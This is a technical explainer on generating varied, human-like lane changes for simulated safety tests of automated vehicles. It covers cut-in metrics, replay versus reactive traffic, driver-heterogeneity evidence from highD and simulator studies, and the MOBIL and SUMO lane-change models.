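# Generating human-like lane changes for simulated tests of automated vehicles, and why differences between drivers matter

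## Lane changes in simulated tests of automated vehicles

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, either on all roads or on a specified kind of road. Its developer has to show that it drives safely, and much of the evidence comes from simulation, where the driving software controls a virtual car, the tested vehicle, among other virtual cars called background vehicles, most of which represent cars driven by people. On a motorway, background vehicles often change lanes, and a lane change that ends in front of the tested vehicle is called a cut-in. People cut in early or late, gently or abruptly, and with plenty of room or hardly any. If the simulated drivers all cut in the same way, the test covers only a small part of what the vehicle will meet on a real motorway, so researchers have tried to build programs whose lane changes vary as much as people's do.

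### Why road driving is not enough

Showing that an automated vehicle is safe by driving it and counting its crashes would take too many miles to be practical. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, using the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a vehicle has a probability R of completing any one mile without a fatal crash, it completes n miles without one with probability Rⁿ. Driving n miles without a fatal crash therefore supports the claim that the vehicle's probability is at least R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). For the human death rate and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would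 need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Fleets have since grown. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about Waymo's cars on city streets, but it excludes freeways and was collected after the cars were on the road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that very few companies have enough mileage for statistics, and that any safety estimate at first deployment rests on tests alone.

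### What a simulated test contains

Developers test automated vehicles on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. Scenario-based testing is widely adopted, typically in simulation, according to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a survey of 91 studies by Song, Ye and colleagues (2025). A scenario specifies a stretch of road, the vehicles on it and some event. The specification for a cut-in can be short. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) lists each vehicle's speed and lane position, the distance that triggers the lane change and the distance the lane change takes. During the test, the simulator advances in small time steps. At each step, the driving software receives data about its surroundings and chooses an action, and the simulator moves every vehicle accordingly.

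At the end of the run, a pass criterion determines the result. It can be as simple as "no collision". nuPlan, a public benchmark for driving software, uses a graded score, described by Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) in *Towards learning-based planning*. The score is a weighted average of progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and distance in time from other road users, multiplied by factors that fall to a half or to zero if the tested vehicle causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or drives against the traffic.

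### One cut-in from start to end

In one example, a background car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway with two lanes in each direction, and is catching up with a lorry. The tested vehicle approaches from behind in the left-hand lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

The driver of the background car first decides whether to pass the lorry, then whether to pull out ahead of the tested vehicle or let it go by and pull out behind it. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of measures of danger in traffic, defines the accepted gap size as the smallest gap at which a driver decides to go, and this varies with the situation. UN Regulation 79 uses a formula to set a minimum distance for cars with an assisted lane-change function, but the formula does not apply to human drivers. According to *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026), the distance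 must be long enough for the approaching vehicle to react, slow to the car's speed at 3 m/s² and still keep a set time gap.

A trajectory is a vehicle's positions over time, sampled at fixed intervals. At 25 samples a second, a six-second lane change is a list of 150 points. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, compress such a list to five numbers. They fit one polynomial to the forward movement and another, of degree five, to the sideways movement, and assume that the car has no sideways speed or acceleration at either end. The five numbers left free are the car's distance from the lane marking at the start and end, its forward speed at the start and end, and the duration.

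Finally, the vehicle behind reacts if it needs to. Two measures describe how urgent its situation is. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) it is still the most used measure of criticality, or how close a situation comes to a collision. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. Suppose the tested vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when the background car enters the left-hand lane 30 metres ahead of it, and the gap closes at 5 m/s. The TTC is 30 / 5 = 6 seconds, and the headway is 30 / 30 = 1 second. The table adds two variants with the tested vehicle at the same speed. Its last column gives the steady braking that just avoids a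 collision if the car in front holds its speed, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap.

| Speed of the car cutting in | Gap | TTC | Time headway | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 30 m | 6 s | 1.0 s | 0.4 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 2 s | 1.0 s | 3.75 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 10 m | none (gap not closing) | 0.33 s | none |

The first two cut-ins have the same headway, but one requires light braking and the other firm braking. The cut-in in the bottom row has no TTC, yet the tested vehicle has a margin of only a third of a second if the car ahead brakes. Comparing generated cut-ins with recorded ones on a single measure can miss such differences.

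TTC also serves as a pass criterion. A fair test should not fail a vehicle for a collision it could not avoid, such as when a car swerves in two metres ahead. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, therefore requires the vehicle to avoid a collision only if the TTC is above a threshold. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) expresses this rule as a reference driver who waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, this driver needs a TTC of 0.35 seconds plus the closing speed in m/s divided by 12. In the middle row of the table, the driver needs 1.6 seconds and the cut-in leaves 2, so a tested vehicle that hit the car would fail.

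The moment at which TTC is measured also matters. A draft EU rule measured it when the other vehicle was 30 centimetres into the lane. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) argues that this mark does not fit everyday dangerous cut-ins, and that a system tracking the other car's sideways speed could recognise the manoeuvre much sooner. The same problem applies to simulation, because two cars can reach the 30-centimetre mark with the same gap and speed after quite different approaches. One may drift over for three seconds while the other darts across in one, giving the tested vehicle much less warning.

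A program that generates lane changes may thus have to choose when to move, which gap to enter and what path to follow. The path is the easiest of these to learn from recordings, because a camera captures positions directly. The decisions are harder to learn because recordings show the lane changes that drivers made, but not those they considered and dropped. A program that generates only paths still needs a rule for placing them in traffic. Much of the danger depends on that placement, since a smooth four-second path that is harmless with 80 metres to spare can be dangerous with eight.

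### Open loop, closed loop and replayed traffic

A background vehicle runs in open loop if it follows a fixed trajectory whatever the tested vehicle does, and in closed loop if it reacts to the tested vehicle. Many papers apply these terms to the tested vehicle instead. Karnchanachari and colleagues, for instance, call a run closed loop when the driving software controls the tested vehicle, even if all the surrounding traffic follows a recording.

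Log replay is the simplest form of open-loop simulation, in which every background vehicle repeats the recorded motion of a real one. The traffic matches human driving as long as the tested vehicle behaves like the recorded car it replaces. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) describes the standard failure, in which the tested vehicle slows down where the recorded car kept its speed, and the replayed car behind drives into it.

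Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens. They ran four driving programs through scenes reconstructed from real recordings, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that followed their recorded path and speed but braked when something blocked them. Under replay, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision. Most of these were not the tested vehicle's fault, under a rule that excuses it when it is standing still or when a faster vehicle hits it from behind. Across 656 paired runs, reacting traffic cut the not-at-fault collisions from 195 to 9. Hard braking by the tested vehicle preceded only 6% of the not-at-fault collisions, so ordinary departures from the recording were enough to cause them. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, which could be due to chance. The four programs ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, though adjacent programs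 were too close to separate. Replay may therefore be adequate for a rough ranking, but it is a poor way to count crashes.

Some researchers still choose replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reacting traffic but tests with replay, because errors in the simulated drivers would otherwise mix with errors in the software under test. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that also replays its traffic, lists unstable or unrealistic behaviour among the drawbacks of reacting vehicles. The worry is fair, as Li and colleagues did not test whether their own reacting traffic matches real driving.

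However, more careful recording cannot fix replay's main problem with cut-ins, which is that the replayed car changes lane at the recorded time and place wherever the tested vehicle is. Suppose a car pulled in 30 metres ahead of the recorded vehicle. If the tested vehicle has driven 2 m/s faster than the recorded one for ten seconds, it is 20 metres further along, and the replayed car pulls in only 10 metres ahead. If it has done so for fifteen seconds, the replayed car steers into its side. Simple reacting traffic solves only part of the problem. nuPlan's reacting vehicles follow the centre line of their lane and adjust their speed by a car-following formula, and those of Li and colleagues stay on their recorded paths. Both kinds brake for the tested vehicle, but they don't start or abandon a lane change because of where it is.

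### Generating lane changes and predicting them

One way to get new lane changes is to use a generative model, a program that learns the patterns in recorded trajectories and produces new trajectories of the same kind. *Transfusor* (Dong, Chen and Labi, 2023), which presents such a model, distinguishes this task from trajectory prediction, though the same kinds of neural network can serve for both. A predictor estimates where a particular car will go from its recent movement, and researchers score it by how far its estimate is from the car's actual path. A generator's output should match the recordings as a collection, in spread as well as on average. Suppose half of all drivers take four seconds to change lane and half take eight, and nothing beforehand tells them apart. A predictor trained to minimise its squared error will predict six seconds, which no driver takes, while a good generator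 will produce four-second and eight-second lane changes in equal numbers.

### The recordings: highD and NGSIM

Transfusor and several other generators are trained on highD, a data set that Krajewski and colleagues made in 2017 and 2018. They hovered a drone beside German motorways at six sites around Cologne, high enough that drivers would hardly notice it, and filmed about 420 metres of road at 25 frames a second. A neural network detected the vehicles, and other software joined the detections into smooth tracks. The detected positions were off by less than 3 centimetres on average. The 60 recordings last 16.5 hours in total and show 110,000 vehicles and more than 11,000 lane changes, 5,600 of which were filmed from start to finish. In 850 of those, a car pulls in from the right ahead of another vehicle, and the team treated them as cut-ins that an automated vehicle might face.

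The older Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) data come from the US Department of Transportation, which filmed two Californian highways in 2005 and 2006 with seven or eight cameras on top of a tall building at each site. The data cover 90 minutes and 9,206 vehicles. The traffic is denser and slower than in highD. No NGSIM vehicle averages more than 75 km/h, whereas *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that highD contains mainly fast traffic. The raw NGSIM tracks also contain serious errors, including impossible accelerations and collisions that never happened, so a model that learned near-misses from them would partly learn tracking errors.

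Near-misses are scarce in highD too. Krajewski and colleagues found critical manoeuvres, mostly tailgating and risky lane changes, but the recorded vehicles cover only 45,000 kilometres in total. Kalra and Paddock give an American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, which implies about 0.05 crashes over that distance. Dong and colleagues call this shortage of the behaviour that tests most need the "curse of sparsity". The drone also flew only by day, in sunshine and without wind, so the data don't show how drivers behave in rain or darkness.

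The worst limitation of the data for studying differences between drivers is that each driver appears only briefly. The median vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds, and there is about one lane change for every ten vehicles. Krajewski and colleagues consider it a privacy advantage that nobody can recognise a driver from the drone's height. But this also means that a commuter recorded on two mornings appears as two unrelated vehicles, and we cannot tell from the data whether a driver who cut in sharply always drives that way or did it once.

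## How much drivers differ, and what an average driver hides

Researchers have to observe the same person many times to find out whether an abrupt lane change comes from an abrupt driver. Driver heterogeneity includes both variation between drivers, where some people consistently leave less room than others, and variation within a driver, where one person leaves plenty of room in the morning and little in the evening. Traffic and vehicles add further variation. A loaded lorry, for example, changes lane slowly whoever drives it. In a simulation, differences between drivers belong in a background vehicle's permanent settings, changes within a driver belong in settings that vary during the run, and the effects of traffic belong in the vehicle's response to its surroundings.

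### Sixty-three drivers in a simulator

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, observed 63 people over four drives each, mainly to see how they respond to automated lorries and to lanes reserved for automated vehicles. They recruited licensed drivers by emailing university students, and 51 of the 63 were under 30. Each participant sat in a fixed seat with a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset, and drove along 12.7 kilometres of three-lane motorway with three sections where traffic joined and left. Each drive took about eight minutes, and each participant had one of four lane layouts. Automated lorries made up 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the traffic, in random order.

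With several drives per person, the team could separate a driver's habits from the variation between drives. They modelled each result, such as the average time headway in a drive, as a sum:

result = overall average + effect of the conditions + driver's offset + remainder

Each driver's offset is the same in all of their drives, and the remainder changes from drive to drive. The offsets' share of the total variance therefore measures how much of the variation is between drivers. This share was 52–61% for the main driving measures, which included average headway and the share of following time at headways below 1.5 seconds. The paper's abstract gives a range of 52–77%, but the upper figure is for heart rate. The experimental conditions accounted for only 2–10%.

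The team also fitted a car-following model to 487 stretches of close following by 56 of the drivers. This gave each driver an equilibrium time gap, the headway at which the model settles behind a vehicle travelling at constant speed. At the median speed of 26.3 m/s, the gap was 1.0 second (26 metres) for the driver at the 10th percentile, 1.6 seconds for the median driver and 2.4 seconds (63 metres) for the driver at the 90th percentile.

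These differences are less stable than they look. The four drives took place within a median of 46 minutes, so they can only show stability within one session. When the team estimated the desired gap separately for each stretch of following, only 16% of the unexplained variance lay between drivers. Another 29% lay between drives by the same person, and 55% between stretches of the same drive. Some of that 55% is estimation error, because a stretch could be as short as 15 seconds. In alternative analyses, the share between drivers ranged from 9% to 37% and was highest when the team used only stretches of 30 seconds or more. Averages over a whole drive even out a person's variation and also include looser following, so they make drivers look more distinct than they do in a single encounter, such as a cut-in.

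Using a personal gap for each driver also improved prediction only a little. The model's error on stretches not used to fit it was 0.339, compared with 0.352 when all drivers shared one gap, and predictions improved for only 27 of the 49 drivers.

The study measures car-following and contains no data on how its participants cut in. The team ended a stretch of following whenever another vehicle cut in, and excluded stretches with much sideways movement. The data therefore don't show whether a driver who follows at a 1.0-second gap would also leave 1.0 second when cutting in. People also tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality, so the differences between participants are more trustworthy than the sizes of the gaps they left.

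An experiment with real cars, also on car-following, attributed a larger share of the variation to differences between drivers. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, used recordings of 11 people who each drove up to 12 times behind a lead vehicle that repeated the same programme of speeds. Differences between drivers made up 75.3% of the residual variance, and differences between runs by the same driver made up 24.7%. The share between drivers is probably higher here partly because everyone faced nearly the same traffic every time.

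### What recordings of lane changes show

The best evidence about how individual drivers change lanes is old. Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004), in *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, fitted a saloon car and an SUV with cameras, radar and other sensors, and lent each vehicle to 16 American commuters for ten days. The commuters drove 23,949 miles with no experimenter on board and made 8,667 lane changes. Of these, 7,196 were single changes, which lasted 6.28 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.01 seconds.

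Other studies report different means but similarly wide spreads. *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway* (Li, Yang and Pan, 2021) covers lane changes by 2,905 cars at one of the highD sites. They took an average of 7.6 seconds to the left and 7.8 to the right, with a standard deviation of 1.6 seconds in both directions and an overall range of 3.6 to 21.6 seconds. *Examining lane change gap acceptance, duration and impact using naturalistic driving data* (Yang, Wang and Quddus, 2019) reports durations from 0.7 to 16.1 seconds over 5,339 lane changes in Shanghai. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives shorter American means of 4.3 seconds on highways and 2.0 on local roads.

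Studies probably disagree on how long a lane change takes partly because they define its duration differently. *Analysis of mandatory and discretionary lane change behaviors for heavy trucks* (2017) notes that researchers have defined it by lane markings, steering angle or the vehicle's heading. A generator can therefore match one study's durations and miss another's by several seconds.

Accepted gaps vary even more relative to their mean. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fancher of 2,607 lane changes, in which the distance to the vehicle ahead averaged 47 metres, with a standard deviation of 32, and was under 21 metres in 27% of cases. For a tested vehicle in the destination lane, the gap behind the car changing lanes matters more. In their own study, Lee and colleagues recorded 8,667 lane changes. In 299 of these (3.4%), another vehicle in the destination lane was alongside or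 less than 9 metres behind when the driver began to move over. They observed no crashes.

Individual commuters also differed in how often they changed lanes, from 0.16 changes per mile to 0.50. All 16 drove both the saloon and the SUV, and the correlation between their rates in the two vehicles, calculated from the published rates, is 0.93. This suggests a habit, but each person drove much the same commute in both vehicles, so some of the consistency may come from the road. In a sample of 500 lane changes weighted towards the riskier ones, turn signal use ranged from 0% for one driver to 92% for another.

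These figures cover how often people change lanes and whether they signal. *Driver Behavior During Overtaking Maneuvers from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* provides evidence on how dangerously individuals change lanes. It identified 326,238 lane changes, including 90,639 in which the driver was catching up with a vehicle ahead. Drivers differed in the lowest time to collision (TTC) they reached, and the differences grew with speed. However, this TTC is measured to the vehicle ahead, and a driver who pulls out late may still leave plenty of room for the traffic behind.

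### Separating the driver from the situation

Some of the variation in how long lane changes take comes from vehicle type and speed rather than the driver's character. In the highD sample, heavy vehicles took about 0.7 seconds longer than cars. Cars moving to the right took 8.7 seconds on average at speeds below 20 m/s and 7.3 seconds above 35 m/s, but durations varied widely at every speed. When the five published speed ranges are weighted by sample size, speed accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the duration of cars' moves to the right. The other 95% combines differences between drivers, changes within drivers and the effects of nearby traffic. Each driver appears only briefly in highD, so nobody can separate these sources using those recordings.

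Urgency has a clearer effect. Lee and colleagues rated how soon each lane change was necessary, based on the TTC to the nearest vehicle in the driver's own lane. The 7,000 single changes in the least urgent category took 6.3 seconds on average, and the 189 in the next category took 5.0. Lorry drivers similarly crossed the lane marking faster when they had to change lane, for example to leave the road, than when they chose to, although the stages before and after the crossing took about as long in both cases. In Shanghai, the reason for changing lane affected the gaps that drivers accepted but not how long the change took.

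A change in traffic can look like a change in drivers. As the share of automated lorries in the simulator rose from 20 to 80%, the proportion of following time that participants spent at headways below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1%. People kept longer gaps behind lorries than behind cars throughout, and with more lorries on the road they followed one more often. Chen and colleagues found no change in how closely participants followed either type of vehicle. Anyone who fitted a new driver model to each traffic mix would have wrongly attributed the drop to a change in how people drive.

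### Do style labels help?

Simulations often represent differences between drivers by giving each background vehicle a driving style, such as cautious or aggressive. Transfusor, for example, generates lane changes from such labels. Elayan and Kontar argue in *Behavioral Heterogeneity as Quantum-Inspired Representation* (March 2026) that fixed labels discard the most useful information, which is how people move between ways of driving as the traffic and their own state change.

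Elayan and Kontar's alternative gives each driver a state that changes every tenth of a second. This state is a matrix describing which combinations of closing speed, acceleration and distance the driver is likely to show. At each step, the model blends the previous state with four general profiles, whose weights depend on traffic density, average speed and the distance to pedestrians and stop signs. It then shifts the result towards what the driver has just done. The model was trained on 4,360 recorded trajectories from a city district and a freeway. The fit improved with a fourth profile but not with a fifth.

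The simulator study supports the objection, since most of the variation in desired gaps there also occurred within drivers. It is less clear that the new model captures differences between people, because its profiles partly describe how much room drivers had. The mean distance to the vehicle ahead is 83 metres in the profile for light traffic and 44 metres in the one for dense traffic. The model also covers only movement behind a leading vehicle, so a simulator would need something similar for lane changes.

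Another weakness of labels is that researchers often attach them to single events. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) used a clustering algorithm to sort 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars into two groups, based on ten features such as duration and the angle at which the car crossed into the new lane. The mean durations of the two groups were 3.56 and 4.58 seconds. They called the groups "cooperative" and "defective", but acknowledge that the names are open to interpretation, that they chose two groups mainly by convention, and that the field has no clear definition of aggressiveness. The algorithm was set to produce two groups, so its result doesn't show that there are two kinds of driver. Each recording also lasts only 20 seconds, so the groups contain lane changes rather than people.

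If a driver has a lasting style, it should show up again on later drives. *Sustained Heterogeneity (2026)* applies this test to simulated cars controlled by language models. Some cars braked harder on average than others during a run, but the order changed in the next run. Most of the variation came from randomness in the models' individual answers, so the apparent differences in style were largely noise. For human drivers, *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling (2025)* offers some evidence of stability. It describes each driver by how abruptly the car's acceleration changes and finds that this measure stays roughly constant during a drive, though one drive is a short period from which to infer a lasting trait.

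Labels let a tester run a test with 10% aggressive drivers, then repeat it with 30%. If the tested vehicle fails mostly against one driving style, the engineers know where to look for the problem. Labels also need much less data than a model of every individual, which can't be built anyway from motorway recordings in which people appear for only seconds. Elayan and Kontar themselves accept that labels can support simplified analysis. A label can also set just the average around which a car's gaps vary, while traffic and chance determine each gap. That would fit the simulator results better than either identical drivers or rigid types.

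### Why an average driver can hide failures

Many simulations still use one driver model for every background vehicle. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey, write that rule-based models capture the overall behaviour of traffic but struggle to reproduce the full range of individual behaviour. Researchers who train a model of a single human driver then copy it to many vehicles. The argument for modelling differences instead has three premises:

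- The tested vehicle fails in the tail of the distribution, for instance only when a cut-in leaves an unusually short gap.
- A minority of drivers produces most of the cases in that tail.
- Replacing everyone with an average driver removes the tail.

If all three are true, a test with average drivers will find too few failures. An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 90% of drivers cut in with a mean time gap of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, while the other 10% have a mean of 1.0 second and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. Suppose also that gaps in each group are normally distributed, that drivers in both groups cut in equally often, and that the tested vehicle fails whenever the gap is below 0.6 seconds.

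For the majority, 0.6 seconds is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a value below that is 0.00023. For the minority, it is 1.33 standard deviations below, and the probability is 0.091. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.00023 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.0093, or about 1 in 107 cut-ins, and the minority causes 98% of these failures.

Suppose a researcher fits one normal curve to everybody's gaps. The mean is 1.9 seconds. The variance is the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them, 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.0 − 1.0)² = 0.243, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49. This curve has the correct mean and spread, but its lower tail is too thin, so it misses more than half of the failures, and simpler models miss even more.

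| Model of the drivers who cut in | Failure rate | Failures in 10,000 cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, as in the real traffic | 1 in 107 | 93 |
| One normal curve fitted to everyone | 1 in 240 | 42 |
| Average driver, mean 1.9 s, standard deviation 0.4 s | 1 in 1,700 | 6 |
| Fixed gap of 1.9 s | none | 0 |

Researchers can end up with an average driver without intending to. One way to calibrate a model with random variation is to run it several times and choose the settings that minimise the average squared distance between the runs and a recording. Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected error is

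‖μ − μ₀‖² + tr Σ + tr Σ₀

Here μ and tr Σ are the mean and total variance of the simulated trajectories, and μ₀ and tr Σ₀ are those of the real ones. The real variance is fixed, so if a setting changes only the simulated variance, the error is smallest when that variance is zero, however much real drivers vary. In a trial on artificial data with a known noise level of 0.47, minimizing this error gave a median estimate of 0. Minimizing the energy score, which also rewards differences between runs when the data justify them, gave 0.38. On the recordings of the 11 drivers, even models calibrated with the energy score varied too little.

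However, a model can sometimes reproduce the tail without including different kinds of driver. A more flexible curve fitted to all the gaps together, without labels for driver type, could reproduce the rate of 1 in 107. The rate would also be the same if everyone drove alike but was in a hurry one time in ten. Lasting differences between drivers start to matter when the tested vehicle meets the same car more than once. The chance that two cut-ins by the same car both leave gaps of less than 0.6 seconds is about 1 in 1,200 if driving styles last, but about 1 in 11,500 if each cut-in is a fresh draw from the whole population.

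The simulator study gives mixed evidence on whether a minority of drivers accounts for the tail. Some participants followed much more closely than others. But 39 of the 63 drivers were involved in the study's 113 rear-end conflicts, in which the TTC to the vehicle ahead fell to 1.5 seconds or less. The simulator logged a contact in 44% of these conflicts. Most of the 39 drivers had closed quickly on a slower vehicle, and had not been following too closely for long. Perhaps only a few drivers habitually keep short headways, although most can end up with a low TTC.

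Whether the tested vehicle fails in the tail, where gaps are shortest, depends on its software, which is why experiments such as HDSim, which tests driving software among mixed driving styles, are necessary. Suppose the vehicle copes well with short gaps but wavers between braking and holding its speed when a cut-in leaves 1.8 to 2.2 seconds. Its failures then occur outside the tail, even if a minority of drivers still produces the shortest gaps and averaging still removes them. In the invented traffic, 34% of cut-ins leave 1.8 to 2.2 seconds, compared with 37% with the average driver, so a test with average drivers would find this fault just as quickly.

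## Rule-based lane changing: MOBIL and SUMO

A simulator that gives every background vehicle the same driver model needs a rule for when to change lanes. One of the best-known rules is MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"), which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007. It compares how nearby vehicles would accelerate or brake with and without the lane change.

### The two conditions

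MOBIL works together with a car-following model, a formula that gives a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which that gap is closing. The simulator applies the formula to the car that may change lane, to the vehicle that would end up behind it (the new follower) and to the vehicle behind it now (the old follower). A vehicle's gain is its acceleration if the car changes lane minus its acceleration if the car stays. As *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) sets out, the driver changes lane when two conditions hold:

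- Safety: new follower's acceleration after the change ≥ −B
- Incentive: own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

B is the hardest braking the driver will force on the new follower, typically 4 m/s². The politeness factor p sets how much the other two drivers' gains count, and the threshold prevents lane changes that bring almost no advantage. In countries where drivers must keep right, a further term favours the right-hand lane.

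Suppose a driver would gain 0.8 m/s² by moving over, the new follower would lose 1.0, the old follower would gain 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. The followers' combined gain is −0.8. If the safety condition holds, the outcome depends on politeness:

| Politeness p | Own gain + p × followers' gain | Changes lane? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | yes |
| 1 | 0.0 | no |

This driver changes lanes only if the politeness factor p is below 0.875. *Driving Intention Recognition and Lane Change Prediction on the Highway* (2019) cites a value of 0.2 from real traffic and uses 0.35 itself, and the driver would change lanes at either value. Politeness can also be negative, which *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) classes as aggressive because the driver then counts other people's losses as a benefit. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*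 points out that including the old follower's gain lets a "pushy" driver induce a slower one ahead to move out of the way.

The safety condition is meant to prevent critical lane changes, which is a drawback if the purpose of the simulation is to test a vehicle against them. A common partner for MOBIL is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). For a follower already travelling at the desired speed, the IDM gives

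acceleration = −a (s*/s)², with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s is the actual gap, s* the follower's desired gap, v the follower's speed and Δv the closing speed. Plausible settings are a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², a time gap T of 1 second and a standstill gap s₀ of 2 metres. With these settings, if a car at 25 m/s pulls in ahead of a vehicle at 30 m/s, s* is 75 metres. If the actual gap is 30 metres, steady braking of 0.4 m/s² would avoid a collision, but the IDM makes the follower brake at about 9.5 m/s² because the gap is far below s*. A MOBIL driver with B = 4 m/s² would therefore refuse this mild cut-in and any other at these speeds that leaves a gap of less than 46 metres.

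Even if both vehicles were travelling at 30 m/s, the MOBIL driver would refuse any gap below 20 metres. Commuters in Lee and colleagues' study sometimes changed lanes with another vehicle less than 9 metres behind, though many of those lane changes probably took place at lower speeds, where the rule allows shorter gaps. Still, identical MOBIL drivers all refuse gaps below a sharp limit, which excludes the cut-ins most likely to expose a fault.

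The tested vehicle runs its own software, so the simulator has to predict its braking with an assumed car-following formula. If the vehicle reacts later than the formula predicts, a cut-in that passed the safety condition can still be dangerous.

### From a decision to a path

MOBIL outputs a decision to change lanes now or stay. It doesn't specify how long the lane change takes or what path the vehicle follows, so the simulator has to supply both.

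SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, has its own lane-change model, which Erdmann (2015) describes in *SUMO's Lane-changing model*. By default, it moves cars between lanes in the crudest way, with a car entirely in its old lane at one time step and entirely in the new lane at the next. An option spreads the change over a fixed duration, during part of which the car occupies both lanes, but Erdmann calls this less mature than the default. Vissim, a commercial simulator, also uses a fixed duration, which is 3 seconds by default according to PTV Group's *Applications and driving behavior parameters of lane changing*.

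A smoother alternative is the fifth-degree polynomial that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to recorded lane changes. Its six coefficients are enough to fix the car's sideways position, speed and acceleration at both ends. With the last two set to zero, as before, the sideways position after time t is

y = w (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/D

Here w is the distance between lane centres and D is the duration of the lane change. Sideways speed peaks at 15w/(8D), halfway through the change. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, the peak is 1.1 m/s for a six-second change and 2.2 m/s for a three-second one.

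One MOBIL decision can lead to quite different tests, because the path the car then takes affects how much warning the tested vehicle gets. A car 1.8 metres wide that starts from the middle of its lane is 30 centimetres into the next lane after 2.4 seconds if the change takes six seconds, and after 1.2 seconds if it takes three. If the car jumps instantly to the next lane, the tested vehicle gets no warning, because software that watches for sideways movement has nothing to detect.

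SUMO also has a sublane model for gradual lane changes. According to SUMO's documentation, each vehicle in this model has a sideways position and speed and can occupy parts of two lanes.

### Why a SUMO car changes lane

SUMO's drivers have more reasons to change lane than MOBIL's comparison of accelerations. In slides on the model, Erdmann lists four kinds of motive:

- Strategic: the driver needs another lane to stay on the planned route.
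- Cooperative: the driver makes room for someone else.
- Tactical: the driver wants to go faster.
- Regulatory: the driver follows a rule such as keeping right.

A driver catching up with a lorry has a tactical reason to pull out. If the driver's exit is just ahead, the strategic reason to stay in the right-hand lane takes priority.

Erdmann designed the model mainly to fix traffic flow, because the previous version had produced unrealistic jams where motorways split, at ramps and in front of intersections. By Erdmann's count, lane changing took 1,620 lines of code, compared with 250 for car-following. Making individual cut-ins look human was secondary, and a model can get the flow right without it.

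### Giving drivers different settings

Modellers usually add driver heterogeneity to such a model by drawing each driver's settings at random when the vehicle enters the simulation. One driver might get a politeness of 0.1 and another 0.6. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) randomised settings across a population of SUMO vehicles, including typical acceleration, the sideways clearance a driver wants and the tendency to keep right. Only a few settings, such as the preferred speed relative to the limit, came from each vehicle's recorded behaviour.

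The resulting drivers are rather alike. Liang's distribution for reaction time runs from 0.88 seconds at the 10th percentile to 1.14 at the 90th. In SUMO, reaction time also sets the shortest time gap at which a car follows. In Chen and colleagues' driving simulator, preferred gaps ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 seconds between the same percentiles. City streets differ from motorways, but a spread as narrow as Liang's would leave out most of the variation that Chen and colleagues found. SUMO does not require such a narrow spread, and a user could widen the distribution.

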